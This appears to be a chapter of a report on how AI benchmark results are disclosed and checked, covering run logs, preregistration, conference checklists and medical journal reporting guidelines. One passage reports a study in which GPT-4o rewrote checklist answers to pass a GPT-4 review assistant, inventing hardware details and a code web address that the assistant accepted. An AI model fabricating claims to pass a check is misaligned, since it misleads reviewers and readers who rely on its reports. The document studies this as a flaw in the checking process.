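A complete log of a run contains each prompt, the model's full answer, the settings, the time and the grader's verdict. A checker can use it to recount the score, confirm the model version and see whether the software retried failed questions. How much an outside evaluator can see depends on its access agreement with the developer.

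Saved answers also let a checker regrade the test. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (2026) examined benchmarks for models that handle images as well as text, and found that part of a score can depend on an unreported grading rule. When a model rambles, this rule determines which part of the text counts as its answer. The paper proposes stating the rule and reporting how often it is applied. Without the saved answers, an outsider can't tell how a different rule would have changed the score.

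An agent's transcripts show how it reached its result. Researchers at Princeton University used a language model to search agent transcripts for broken rules, quote the evidence and rate the severity of each violation. On a customer-service test, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which the final scores did not show. The researchers also found errors in the test's grading, and removing the affected tasks changed how well the agents seemed to judge their own chances of success.

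A few transcripts are much less useful than all of them. Five per evaluation, the number in the EU's Code of Practice, are enough to show what the questions and answers looked like, but not to confirm a score on 500 questions or to show whether they came from the best of several runs.

A complete log of one run doesn't show what happened in the others. A checker who suspects selection needs the records of every run and has to look for gaps, such as skipped run numbers or unexplained computing time. If an evaluator pays to use another company's model, the bill is fairly independent evidence of how many runs there were. A developer testing its own model on its own servers has no such outside record, so it could delete unwanted runs and hand over a log with no visible gaps.

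Asking for logs still helps because it makes hiding runs riskier. A company can easily leave four runs out of an announcement and excuse the omission as an oversight, but deleting their records after a regulator has asked for them is deliberate deception. The deletion probably also involves several employees, and is much more dangerous for the company if one of them talks.

### Registering runs in advance

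Registration means filing a time-stamped plan with someone else before running the test. It is the only one of these checks that can reveal discarded runs without relying on the developer's own records. If a conference or regulator accepts only scores from runs registered beforehand, a developer who wants to choose between five runs has to register all five, and anyone can see that four have no published result.

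The developer can still rehearse in private, but this has little effect. If it runs the test five times in secret and then registers and performs a sixth run, the expected score of that run is still 60%, however lucky the best rehearsal was.

Medicine has the longest experience with this. According to *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, drug developers had a strong incentive to show that their drugs worked, and evidence of side effects or ineffectiveness often stayed hidden. The US registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000 and now holds more than half a million entries. DIA Global Forum's *Accelerating AI Trust by Establishing Outcomes in Clinical Trials Registry* credits mandatory registration and reporting with bringing negative results into the public record even when they are commercially inconvenient. Preclinical research has no comparable mandate, and its negative results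 often go unpublished. This contrast suggests that mandates help, though the two kinds of research also differ in other ways.

Vaccaro also cites evidence that preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results than other studies. We would expect this if registration reduces selective reporting, but it may be partly because careful researchers are probably more eager to register.

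Several proposals would bring registration to AI. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* (2023) suggested that researchers answer set questions before training a model. *No LLM Solved Yu Tsumura's 554th Problem* (2025) called for evaluations with time limits fixed in advance, partly because outsiders will struggle to rule out human help when a model is very slow and expensive. *PREP-Eval*, two of whose authors work at the AI Office, has evaluators register their plan before the test and explain any departure from it.

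Hardly anyone uses registration yet. Reuel and colleagues' database has a field for a link to a registration, and it was empty for all 635 benchmarks. *Reproducibility* (2025) noted that AI conferences and journals did not require registration, and acknowledged that registering can make projects longer and more stressful.

Vaccaro's template is probably the most useful for sampling disclosure. It requires the exact model version, the full prompts, temperature, top-p, seeds, token limits and retry limits. Researchers must also state how many prompts and models they tried beforehand, and confirm that they haven't started collecting data. They can change the design partway through if they registered a rule for doing so, such as a rule to switch to harder questions when accuracy exceeds 90%.

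Vaccaro argues that cheap experiments need registration more than expensive ones, because cost no longer stops anyone from trying hundreds of versions. This is a reply to some economists who object that registration is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro seems right about the need, but low cost also makes cheating easier. A developer could finish five runs, register a plan, and present the best old run as a new one.

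A time stamp alone doesn't prevent that. *PRML tamper evident pre commitment for AI evaluation claims* is a funding pitch from the maker of a registration tool that hashes a plan and has an independent authority time-stamp the hash. Anyone can later verify that the plan existed at that time and hasn't changed. The maker acknowledges that the tool can't yet connect the plan to evidence from the run.

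The best way to close this gap is to keep the test questions secret until after registration, so that no earlier run exists to pass off as new. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that NIST has started a programme that tests models on blind data. Alternatively, an outside evaluator can carry out the registered run.

Registration is weaker against developers who search for a flattering set-up before registering it, because that set-up's advantage carries over to a fresh run. A dishonest developer would leave the earlier work out of the registered plan, though honest researchers can declare it. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), for example, froze and hashed its plan on October 3, 2026, and disclosed in it that three of the 13 training runs in one group were made before the freeze.

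Thomas and colleagues propose registering the plan and then running it on the next suitable model that anyone releases, because nobody can tune a prompt to a model they can't use yet. They tested this on two tasks with known answers, using 20 models and 11 set-ups. When a set-up had produced a false finding on one model, it did not produce one on the next in 73.9% of cases on one task and 72.7% on the other. They then registered their own experiment, and six of the seven set-ups that had previously produced false findings did not do so on the first eligible new model. This is a good safeguard for researchers who study other companies' models, but it does little to restrain a developer testing its own, because the developer can use the next model long before its release.

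The duty to register only needs to cover runs whose scores developers may want to publish or show to a regulator, since registering every internal test would be absurd. Such a duty is harder to enforce than in medicine, where trials are difficult to hide because they need patients and hospitals. A developer can run a benchmark on its own computers without anyone outside knowing, so registration works only if whoever receives the scores is willing to reject unregistered ones.

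## Conference checklists

Researchers badly want conferences to accept their papers, so a conference can require a sampling disclosure and reject papers that lack one. NeurIPS rejects papers submitted without a completed checklist, but it does little to check whether the answers are true. It has also replaced a factual question about the number of runs with a vaguer one about statistics.

### How the question changed

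*Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) describes the first version of the NeurIPS reproducibility checklist. NeurIPS tried it out on the papers it had accepted in 2018, then required it for every submission in 2019. Authors answered yes, no or not applicable to each item and could add a comment. The items included the exact number of evaluation runs, error bars, excluded data and the choice of hyperparameters, which are settings that researchers pick themselves, such as how fast a model learns.

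In 2021 the conference introduced a broader checklist that also covered ethics and social impact. NeurIPS (2021) acknowledged taking some of its exact wording from the earlier list, but it dropped the item on the number of runs. The only question about statistics was whether authors had reported error bars, for example "with respect to the random seed after running experiments multiple times". This still encouraged repeated runs, but authors could answer yes without stating how many they had done.

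In 2023 the NeurIPS checklist began to accept other information about statistical significance in place of error bars, so a significance test on a single run was enough. By 2024 the checklist question no longer mentioned seeds or repeated runs. It asked whether the paper had error bars "suitably and correctly defined" or "other appropriate information" about significance, and the 2026 wording is the same.

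The guidelines under the question have grown much longer. Under the 2026 version, which appears in the checklist attached to *Neural Visual Decoding via Cognitive guided Adaptive Blurring and Information Constrained Alignment* (2026), authors should state which source of variation their error bars capture, how they calculated them, what they assumed, and whether the bars show the standard deviation or the standard error. That last distinction is useful because with five runs the standard deviation is more than twice the standard error. But authors can follow all of this advice without stating how many runs they did.

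### What happens to the answers

Under NeurIPS's checklist guidelines, papers without the checklist are desk rejected (rejected without review). Reviewers see the completed checklist, and it is published with the paper if the paper is accepted. The 2026 main-track handbook invites reviewers to use the checklist but doesn't require them to, and it reminds them that a "no" is typically not grounds for rejection. This seems right, since authors who expected a "no" to get their paper rejected would answer "yes" even if it were untrue.

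The handbook states no penalty for a false "Yes". It sets penalties for plagiarism and for colluding with reviewers, and grossly negligent reviewers can lose their own submissions. A proven lie on the checklist might still break a more general rule. The conference's Code of Conduct covers fraud, and under its Code of Ethics, papers should come with enough information to reproduce the results. NeurIPS can investigate a breach of the Code of Ethics after the conference and revoke a paper's published status. It also has an academic integrity policy. But somebody would have to notice the false answer and show that the error bars were not "suitable", which is a matter of opinion.

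ACL Rolling Review, a reviewing system for research on language processing, is stricter about how authors answer. They must name the section of the paper that contains the information for each "Yes", and explain why or supply what is missing for each "No". ACL Rolling Review desk rejects papers that systematically fail to do this. Reviewers can check the named section for the information, which makes a careless "Yes" much riskier.

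There is some evidence that reviewers miss problems far easier to spot than an unreported run. Jessica Hullman's *Machine learning research is not serious research* (2026) reports that an independent analysis found at least 53 accepted NeurIPS 2025 papers with a hallucinated reference to a work that doesn't exist. Anyone can check a reference with a quick search. Computer scientists disagreed about whether the conference should retract such papers or let the authors correct them.

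Correcting an accepted paper is also hard. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) propose that conferences open a "Refutations and Critiques" track for this purpose. Schaeffer (2026) describes a paper on a new way of sampling from language models that ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference, selected for an oral presentation in 2025. Schaeffer alleges that the paper omitted baseline data, used the wrong statistical tests and cherry-picked scores, and that a prize-winning NeurIPS paper then relied on its conclusion. This is one critic's account, but it is plausible that almost any sampling method can look like the best if researchers tune it more than its rivals.

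### How authors answer

Several papers posted online in 2026 have the checklist attached. The examples here show how much the answers vary, though they aren't a random sample.

*Lost in the Request* (2026), a study of email agents, answers "Yes" and lists exact McNemar tests, paired bootstrap tests, confidence intervals and p-values. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) also answers "Yes", citing 95% confidence intervals in an appendix, and says where to find its sampling settings in its answer to a different question. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) gives a much less helpful "Yes". Its whole justification is "All non-deterministic results contain such information", so the reader has to search the paper for it.

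Some of the "No" answers are more informative than the three "Yes" answers, none of which gives the number of runs. *Learn from the Gap* (2026) answered "No" and explained that its main experiments were done with a single run because training was expensive.

*ToolSearcher* (2026) answered "No" on the grounds that error bars would take too much computing. That is a fair reason for not training a model several times, but not for leaving out an error bar for the choice of test questions, which anyone can calculate in seconds from the results of a single run.

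*Retrieval is Enough* (2026) answered "No", but stated that all its error bars were much smaller than the measured effects and that every effect was statistically significant. If so, the researchers had presumably calculated the error bars and could have printed them.

### Why greedy decoding still leaves uncertainty

*EHRNote-ChatQA* (2026) tests how well models answer questions about hospital discharge summaries. The researchers answered "No" because they had used greedy decoding (temperature 0) for the 15 models whose temperature could be set. They reasoned that these models' outputs were deterministic, so "error bars do not apply".

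This explanation has two small problems. Temperature 0 often doesn't make outputs repeatable in practice, as the Thinking Machines experiment showed, and the explanation doesn't cover models whose temperature can't be set.

The larger problem is that the test has a limited number of questions. Suppose a model gives identical answers every time and gets 60% of 500 questions right. Another 500 questions of the same kind would include a different mix of easy and hard ones, so the score would change. The standard error of the score is 2.2 points.

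That is the same as for the randomly sampled model in the earlier example, where sampling contributed 1.5 points and the choice of questions about 1.6. Greedy decoding removes the sampling part, but it also makes the model get each question either always right or always wrong. The questions then differ more from one another, which raises their part to the full 2.2. At the same score, a single greedy run is therefore no more precise about questions of this kind than a single random one.

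Leaving aside the small problems, the researchers' answer would be correct if they only wanted to describe how the models did on those particular questions. But a hospital choosing a model cares how it will do on its own patients' records, which aren't in the test.

Error bars also matter when comparing two models that use greedy decoding. Course notes from the University of Edinburgh recommend comparing models case by case, and point out that we can be sure which of two models is better without knowing precisely how good either is. For answers marked right or wrong, the McNemar test makes this comparison using only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong.

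Suppose model A gets 300 of the 500 questions right and model B gets 315, a lead of three percentage points. If B alone solved 25 questions and A alone solved 10, equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in 60. If B alone solved 115 and A alone solved 100, the chance would be about one in three. Both cases give the same two scores, so a reader who sees only the scores can't tell which case occurred, even if both models used greedy decoding.

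*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) also used greedy decoding and answered "No", but its explanation was better. It stated that the scores came from fixed sets of benchmark questions and that it had no confidence intervals from repeated seeds, rather than claiming that error bars were inapplicable.

### What the checklist leaves out

The statistics question covers only the last of the eight items that a full disclosure needs. Other questions on the checklist cover some of the rest, usually in general terms, and the 2019 version covered more of them.

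| Item | 2019 checklist | 2024 checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | A clear description of the model | Only under general experimental details |
| Number of items | Sample size and excluded data | Data splits |
| Attempts per item | Not named | Not named |
| Number of runs | Exact number of evaluation runs | Not named |
| Settings | All hyperparameters used | Hyperparameters |
| Aggregation | The measure or statistic used | Not named |
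| Selection rule | For hyperparameters only | For hyperparameters only |
| Uncertainty | Error bars, and an average with its variation | Error bars or other information on significance |

Conscientious authors will report the missing facts anyway, but others can leave them out and still answer every question truthfully. For example, the developer who published the best of five runs could report 62%, plus or minus 4.3 points, and truthfully answer "Yes" to the statistics question. The 2019 item would at least have made the developer either write "five" or lie, although the developer might have argued that "evaluation runs" meant only the published ones.

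### Evidence on whether checklists work

When NeurIPS first required the reproducibility checklist in 2019, authors marked error bars as not applicable for 36% of papers. Pineau and colleagues found this surprising, since authors said they had clearly defined their measures or statistics in 87% of papers. Theory papers can't explain most of the "not applicable" answers, because only 9% of submissions listed theory as their main subject. For 89% of papers, authors said they had described how they ran their experiments, so for at least a quarter of all papers they must have said this and still marked error bars as not applicable.

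Only 34% of reviewers said the checklist answers were useful for evaluating the paper. The answers also weren't always reliable. About 40% of authors reported supplying code, but no reviewer confirmed this for almost 30% of those papers. Some reviewers may have overlooked the code. Still, the existence of code is one of the easiest things on the checklist to verify, so the answers about statistics are probably no more accurate. Pineau and colleagues reported no conclusive evidence that the programme had improved papers.

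The largest study, *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023), analysed 10,405 responses to a similar checklist for language-processing research, from four conferences in 2020 and 2021. It compared accepted papers' answers with 50 papers from 2018, before the checklist existed. Smith, Dodge and three colleagues had checked those 50 papers by hand for the 2019 study that introduced the checklist. Reporting appeared to have risen on 8 of the 10 comparable items, including summary statistics such as averages and error bars.

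This evidence is encouraging but fairly weak. The 2018 figures come from people who read the papers, and the later ones come from authors describing their own work, so part of the rise may be due to authors ticking "Yes" too readily. Habits might also have improved without the checklist. Magnusson and colleagues acknowledge that the later figures are probably too high. They also found that the answers barely changed from one conference to the next, which suggests that any improvement soon levelled off.

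The wording of a checklist item strongly affected the share of "Yes" answers. One conference asked for performance as a function of the number of hyperparameter settings tried, or something similar. A year later, it asked for any summary statistics of the results. The share of "Yes" answers differed by 27 percentage points between the two years, presumably more because the second question was easier than because the statistics had improved.

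Papers with more "Yes" answers were also more likely to be accepted. When Magnusson and colleagues grouped submissions by their number of "Yes" answers, that number accounted for about half of the variation in acceptance rates between groups ($r^2=0.53$). Grouping averages away most of the differences between papers, so this figure doesn't apply to individual papers. The correlation also doesn't show that disclosure causes acceptance. Careful researchers probably write better papers and also have more to report, and a paper with few experiments will have more items marked "not applicable".

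The main exception was the 664 papers, about 6%, that answered "Yes" to everything. Their acceptance rate was 3 to 10 percentage points below average, depending on the conference. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some of these authors were rushing through the form. They take the low acceptance rate as a sign that reviewers judged the papers themselves and weren't swayed by the checklist answers. It also suggests that authors are rarely penalized for a false "Yes" itself.

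Magnusson and colleagues recommended publishing the checklist answers so readers could compare them with the paper. NeurIPS already does this, so anyone can examine the 2026 answers above.

### Checking the answers with a language model

A language model might be able to check the answers if reviewers don't have time. Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024) tested this at NeurIPS 2024 in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*. Authors could choose to submit a draft to an assistant built on GPT-4, which received 234 submissions, including some repeats. For each of the 15 checklist questions, GPT-4 read the paper, the answer and the justification, then wrote comments and gave a score, which only the authors saw.

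Of the 63 authors who completed surveys both before and after using the assistant, about 70% found it useful and 70% planned to change something. But of the 52 people who described problems, 20 complained of inaccuracy and 14 found the assistant too strict. It recommended that every author improve at least 8 of the 15 answers, so its warnings did little to separate good papers from bad ones. When authors resubmitted a paper without changing an answer or its justification, the assistant's verdict on that answer still changed 19% of the time, although edits elsewhere in the paper may explain some of these changes.

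Goldberg and colleagues then tested whether authors could cheat. They gave another model, GPT-4o, the assistant's feedback and had it rewrite the justifications, with three attempts for each paper and no changes to the paper itself. Average scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. In some of the new justifications, GPT-4o described hardware that the paper never mentioned and made up a web address for the code, and the assistant accepted both. NeurIPS (2024) concluded that such an assistant could help authors but might be a poor substitute for human review.

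Models have improved a lot since then, and a current one would probably notice that the hardware description wasn't in the paper. A good automated checker could do a lot to enforce a rule that every "Yes" must point to a real passage. But it still couldn't detect four discarded runs that the paper doesn't mention, because the evidence is on the authors' computers.

### Are the statistics rules worth having?

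The computer scientist Ben Recht thinks NeurIPS should scrap most of this. In 2025 Recht mocked the checklist's growing list of statistical instructions and called statistics "a bunch of arbitrary rules". In *metascience of pull requests*, Recht (2025) argues that machine learning progressed largely without significance tests, that the advice of classical statistics would have held it back, and that systematic errors matter more than sampling errors. If researchers share their code, others can run it and decide whether the method works. Recht therefore wants conferences to require open code, data and models, and blames corporate interests for the lack of such a requirement.

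Recht is right that an error bar can distract from bigger problems. OpenAI's choice of answer format on the virology test hid a nine-point improvement that a confidence interval would not have revealed. Open code would also help a reviewer far more than a paragraph about normal distributions.

The best reply is in Hullman's (2025) post, *Opportunities for interpretable statistics for large language models*, and the discussion below it. Researchers usually claim that a method is better in general, not just that it won a few particular tests, and readers need some way to hold them to that claim. Hullman shares the worry that statistics can make weak work look rigorous, but asks what else would limit hype if authors don't have to report uncertainty.

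Open code only partly answers this. It lets others repeat an experiment, but the published code looks the same whether the authors ran it once or twenty times. Code is also less useful when the model belongs to a company that may change or withdraw it. Recht accepts that closed models are a problem and doubts that outsiders can learn much from experiments on them.

Most of a sampling disclosure consists of plain facts about what somebody did, such as the number of runs, the temperature and the selection rule, rather than the kind of statistics Recht objects to. Recht has also argued that when a test has only 15 questions, readers don't need statistics and can just look at the answers. That's reasonable, but they need to know whether each answer is the model's first attempt or the best of 50.

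The statistician Andrew Gelman (2025), in *Steering a middle ground between two extreme takes*, agrees with Recht about the NeurIPS checklist and with Hullman about statistics. He calls the checklist "absolutely nuts", and particularly dislikes its advice to prefer a "2-sigma error bar" to a "96% CI" when authors haven't verified that their errors are normally distributed. (Two standard errors either side of the mean cover 95.4% of a normal distribution.) But he points out that a bad checklist doesn't show that statistics has nothing to offer.

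NeurIPS could delete most of its statistical guidelines and instead ask authors how many evaluation runs they started, how many attempts the model made at each question, and which results the paper reports. The form would be shorter, and anyone who answered falsely would clearly be lying.

### Evaluation papers and product launches

NeurIPS has a separate track for papers about evaluations and datasets, and its 2026 rules go further than the main track's. The main-track reviewing guidelines (2026) ask reviewers whether claims are well supported, but don't mention error bars, runs or sampling settings. The reviewing guidelines for evaluation papers (2026) ask whether another team could re-run a benchmark from the paper alone, and whether new evaluation methods are statistically sound. A paper whose main contribution is a software tool normally has to come with working code. Other authors who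 withhold their code must justify it, and reviewers can reject a paper if they can't assess its claims without the code. Claims in papers that audit earlier evaluations "must be independently verifiable".

These rules should help with missing prompts, settings and grading code. They help less with selective reporting, because they don't specifically require disclosure of the number of runs, and re-running a test is a poor way to detect a lucky score.

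The track also shows that a conference can enforce a rule strictly when compliance is easy to check. Submissions of new datasets must include a description in a standard format called Croissant. The organisers checked for it after the deadline and desk rejected submissions that clearly lacked it. They could enforce reporting of a run count the same way by making it a required field. Software could easily detect an empty field, though it couldn't verify the number.

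Conference checklists don't cover most of the scores that developers announce when they launch a model. Reviewing for NeurIPS 2026 began on May 29 and authors got their decisions on September 24, and companies won't delay a product for four months to have reviewers check its error bars. They publish these results in blog posts and model cards, and Recht cites an observation that they are moving towards giving up academic publishing altogether. For instance, Anthropic published its 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 in a system card, where the company decided what to disclose.

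## Journal policies and reporting guidelines

Journals have more time than conferences and more chances to enforce disclosure. They can require a completed form with each manuscript, have an editor check it before peer review, delay acceptance until the manuscript includes any missing details, and publish corrections if problems emerge later. Medical journals offer the best examples because doctors have published hundreds of studies testing chatbots on medical questions, and researchers have written reporting guidelines for those studies. It is too early to know how well these guidelines work, but older evidence from animal research and clinical trials suggests that forms do little to improve reporting unless editors read them.

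### Endorsing a guideline and requiring it

A reporting guideline is a list of facts that a paper should contain. Authors can ignore a guideline that a journal only endorses, but a journal that requires one will not process a paper without the completed checklist.

Endorsing a reporting guideline takes a journal almost no effort, so it is common. In *Open Science and Reporting Animal Studies* (2014), the publisher PLOS reported that 300 journals had endorsed ARRIVE, a guideline for reporting animal experiments, and argued that journals also need to implement such standards. *ARRIVE has not ARRIVEd* examined papers on animal anaesthesia, pain relief and welfare. Among those published in 2015, papers in journals that supported ARRIVE did not report significantly more items in full than papers in other journals.

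Readers can easily mistake a journal's endorsement of a reporting guideline for a requirement to follow it. The *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) was on the official list of journals endorsing CONSORT, the guideline for randomised trials. However, it told Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues in 2015 that it found parts of CONSORT useful but had never required authors to comply with it (*COMPare*, 2019).

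### What the guidelines for language models ask

TRIPOD-LLM, which appeared online on July 25, 2024, extends an older guideline for medical prediction models. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (2026) counts 19 main items and 50 subitems in it. MI-CLEAR-LLM followed on September 12 and sets out the minimum that studies of language models' accuracy in healthcare should report.

Under MI-CLEAR-LLM, researchers should report how many times they queried the model, how they combined several answers into one result, and how well the answers agreed. In *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, Suh, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used the two guidelines to draw up a longer list of what a study should report, adding the exact model version, the date of access, the full prompts, and settings such as temperature, top-p and random seed.

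This list covers much more of a sampling disclosure than the NeurIPS checklist does, including the number of attempts. The question about temperature is harder to answer because people who use a chatbot through its ordinary website usually can't see or change the setting. Journals should accept "website default, not shown" as a complete answer in that case.

Neither guideline binds authors until a journal adopts it. Some authors do submit a checklist. *The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios* (2026), for example, has a completed TRIPOD-LLM checklist in its supplement that matches each item to a section of the paper, but this doesn't show that the journal required it. Authors can tell whether a journal requires either guideline by checking its instructions for what happens to a paper submitted without the checklist.

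### What medical papers report

Suh and colleagues examined 246 radiology studies published between November 30, 2022, the day ChatGPT came out, and the end of 2024. Every study named its model, but only 27.6% gave the exact version, 41.1% gave the full prompts, 22.8% stated the number of query attempts, and 16.7% mentioned settings such as temperature.

Of the 56 studies that reported the number of attempts, 51 had made more than one. Researchers who queried the model only once evidently saw little reason to report it. When a paper omits the number, a single attempt is probably the most likely explanation, but readers can't rule out that the researchers made several attempts and reported the best one. Nine of the 51 studies with repeated queries didn't explain how they had combined the results.

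Earlier studies of chatbots that give health advice were no better at reporting settings. *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (Huo, Boyle and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 137 such studies, found in a search that ended in October 2023. Of these, 35.0% reported the number of queries and only two studies reported the temperature. Almost half published the chatbot's answers in full, so readers could regrade them.

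*Analyzing evaluation methods for large language models in the medical field* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) examined 142 evaluations from the first nine months of 2023. Researchers had not repeated their queries in about 76% of the evaluations that used exam questions and 71% of those in which medical professionals graded the answers. These figures are probably a little too high, because reviewers can't count repeats that a paper doesn't mention.

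Newer reviews are small and not much more encouraging. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* (2025) applied TRIPOD-LLM to 23 studies of kidney medicine and found that many omitted details of the model set-up and prompts. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* (2026) covered eight studies, of which only two reported any model parameters, one mentioned a reporting guideline for language models, and none printed its prompts in full.

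### Why the radiology review can't show that the guidelines failed

Suh and colleagues also compared studies published before and after TRIPOD-LLM came out.

| Item reported | Before July 25, 2024 (124 studies) | From July 25, 2024 (122 studies) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts | 27.4% | 18.0% | 0.08 |
| Settings such as temperature | 13.7% | 19.4% | 0.31 |
| Exact model version | 26.6% | 28.7% | 0.71 |
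| Full prompts | 51.6% | 30.3% | below 0.001 |

Only the fall in full prompts was statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

The row on settings contains two errors. The review counted 24 of 122 later studies that mentioned settings, which is 19.7%, not 19.4%. Rerunning the same statistical test on the review's counts gives a p-value of 0.21, not 0.31. The main text also gives the overall share as 13.8%, but the abstract and the table give 16.7%, which matches the table's counts. With these errors corrected, the change is still not statistically significant.

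The review doesn't show that the guidelines are ineffective. It grouped studies by publication date and ended on December 31, 2024, so most authors in the later group had probably submitted their papers before either guideline existed. Processing times at the journal *PLOS ONE* give a rough idea of the delay. For animal studies submitted in 2015, the median times were 9 days to assign an editor, 28 to reach a first decision, 41 for the authors to revise and 31 to reach a final decision, a total of 109 days. At that pace, a paper submitted on the day TRIPOD-LLM appeared would be accepted on November 11, and one submitted on the day MI-CLEAR-LLM appeared would be accepted on December 30, one day before the review's cut-off.

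Many of the experiments must have been even older. An author who learns of a guideline while writing up a study can add the temperature if someone recorded it, but can't query the original version of a chatbot if its developer has since updated it.

The comparison is also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the change in reporting of settings runs from a 3-point fall to a 15-point rise, so the guidelines could have helped considerably without the review detecting it. The review also tested only what happened after researchers published the guidelines, not what happens when a journal requires authors to follow them. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that the follow-up was too short to measure the guidelines' immediate effect.

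### A required form that nobody checked

Animal research offers a much stronger test. Hair, Macleod and colleagues ran an experiment at *PLOS ONE* (*A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, 2019), which until then had encouraged authors to follow the ARRIVE guidelines but hadn't required the checklist. Between March and June 2015, they randomly divided 1,689 manuscripts into two groups. The journal handled one group as usual. It required authors in the other group to return a completed ARRIVE checklist, with the page on which each item appeared, before their papers could advance. Authors, editors and reviewers didn't know they were part of an experiment.

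The journal accepted 672 of the papers, and trained assessors scored them without knowing which group each came from. No paper met all 38 checklist items. The median paper met 36.8% of the relevant items in the ordinary group and 39.5% in the checklist group. The checklist group did significantly better on only one item. In that group, 74.1% of papers properly described the animals' living conditions, such as food and lighting, compared with 52.1% in the ordinary group.

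The checklist probably slightly improved reporting on other items too. Reporting was better in the checklist group on 29 of the 38 items and worse on six, usually by a few points. Hair and colleagues designed the trial to detect differences of about 20 points on a single item, so it couldn't confirm smaller gains. Still, this is little improvement for a long form that also raised the median time in the editorial office from six days to nine.

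The journal didn't strictly enforce the checklist requirement. If authors ignored two requests for the checklist, the journal sent their paper on anyway, and 31 of the 332 accepted papers in the checklist group never had one. The bigger weakness was that nobody compared the completed checklists with the papers, so authors could claim without consequence that an item was on page 6 when it wasn't in the paper at all.

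There is some evidence that authors fill in such forms wrongly. Blanco, Biggane and colleagues (2018), in *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors*, found that checklists for clinical trials matched the published papers in only one of six studies. *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* found similar mismatches in animal research, though it had only three checklists to examine. Some authors had marked information about the animals' health and welfare as "not relevant".

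### A form that editors enforced

The Nature journals had more success. From May 2013, they required life sciences authors to complete a checklist while revising their papers, showing where the paper covered each point. *Did a change in Nature journals' editorial policy for life sciences research* (2019) compared papers from before and after the change, along with papers on similar topics in other journals. It focused on whether authors discussed random allocation, blinding (keeping researchers unaware of which animals got the treatment), the sample size calculation, and the exclusion of animals from the analysis.

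The share of animal studies that covered all four items rose from 0 of 203 to 31 of 189. In the other journals, only one study in each period covered all four. The *PLOS ONE* trial measured the same items, and its results were very different.

| Item reported | *PLOS ONE*, no checklist | *PLOS ONE*, checklist requested | Nature journals, before | Nature journals, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random allocation | 29% | 42% | 10% | 68% |
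| Blinding | 19% | 19% | 6% | 63% |
| Sample-size calculation | 4% | 8% | 4% | 64% |
| Exclusions | 13% | 15% | 14% | 31% |
| All four | 1.5% | 0.9% | 0% | 16.4% |

The assessors in the two studies didn't use identical questions, so the changes are more comparable than the levels.

Most of the improvement in reporting at the Nature journals came from authors disclosing that they hadn't taken a precaution. After the change, 42 of 184 papers reported blinding and another 73 stated that there was none. This is a good result for a disclosure rule. A chatbot study could similarly state "we asked each question once", which takes almost no effort to write and helps readers judge how cautious to be.

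Of the items tested, the closest to the number of AI runs was how many times an experiment had been repeated. In animal studies, the share of papers reporting this rose from 23% to 37% at the Nature journals and stayed at about 20% at other journals. The rise was not statistically significant after a correction for the many items tested. Authors seem much more willing to define their error bars, which 88% of the papers did before the checklist and 92% did afterward. *A checklist is associated with increased quality of reporting preclinical biomedical research* (2017), which also studied Nature's checklist, found that about half of the articles it examined didn't give exact sample sizes for all their data.

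The Nature evidence is weaker in one respect, because nobody assigned papers to the checklist at random. Editors and reviewers may have become stricter about all reporting at the same time, but that would still be enforcement by people who read the papers, which the *PLOS ONE* trial lacked. Hair and colleagues also cite an earlier randomised trial in which checking papers against a guideline during peer review improved the final manuscripts. Together, these results make it fairly likely that most of the benefit comes from checking rather than from the form.

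### What an editor has to do

An editor who checks a form turns to the page the author cites and holds the paper back if the fact isn't there. Timing probably helps too, because authors revising a paper for *Nature* are close to a publication they badly want and have good reason to add a missing sentence.

Checklists are hard to enforce because checking compliance takes so much work. *PLOS ONE* received about 44,000 submissions a year at the time of the trial, and no editor could check 38 items in each. In the Nature study, 35 trained assessors needed 17 months to score fewer than 900 papers. They typically agreed 82% of the time, but on one statistical question they agreed no more often than chance, so a journal that enforced it would be treating authors arbitrarily.

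Both problems are reasons to ask a short core set of factual questions, such as which model version was used, how many attempts were made, what the settings were and how the researchers chose between answers. An editorial assistant who knows no statistics could probably check within minutes whether a chatbot study answers them. This check would catch omissions but not false answers.

### Correcting papers after publication

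A journal can still correct a false or incomplete report after publishing it. Goldacre and colleagues tested how willing journals were to do this. They took all 67 randomised trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015, and compared the outcomes in each paper with those the researchers had planned to measure.

Switching outcomes is similar to publishing the best of five runs. Researchers who measure a dozen outcomes and report only the ones that came out well make a treatment look better than it is. CONSORT allows researchers to change their outcomes if they declare and explain the change in the paper. Of the 67 trials, 58 had discrepancies that broke this rule. The papers added an average of 5.4 undeclared new outcomes each.

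The team sent the journals a short, factual letter about each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23.

| Journal | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 20 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 20 | 16 |
| *JAMA* | 11 | 0 |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 2 | 2 |

*The Lancet* took 150 days on average. The *BMJ* published its two letters only as online comments, but it formally corrected one of the trials.

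The editors of *NEJM* and *JAMA* defended the omissions by saying they didn't have space for every planned outcome, which is hard to accept when the papers had room for so many unplanned ones. *NEJM*'s editors added that interested readers could compare the paper with the trial's registration and protocol. That comparison took Goldacre and colleagues one to seven hours per trial, so few readers will do it.

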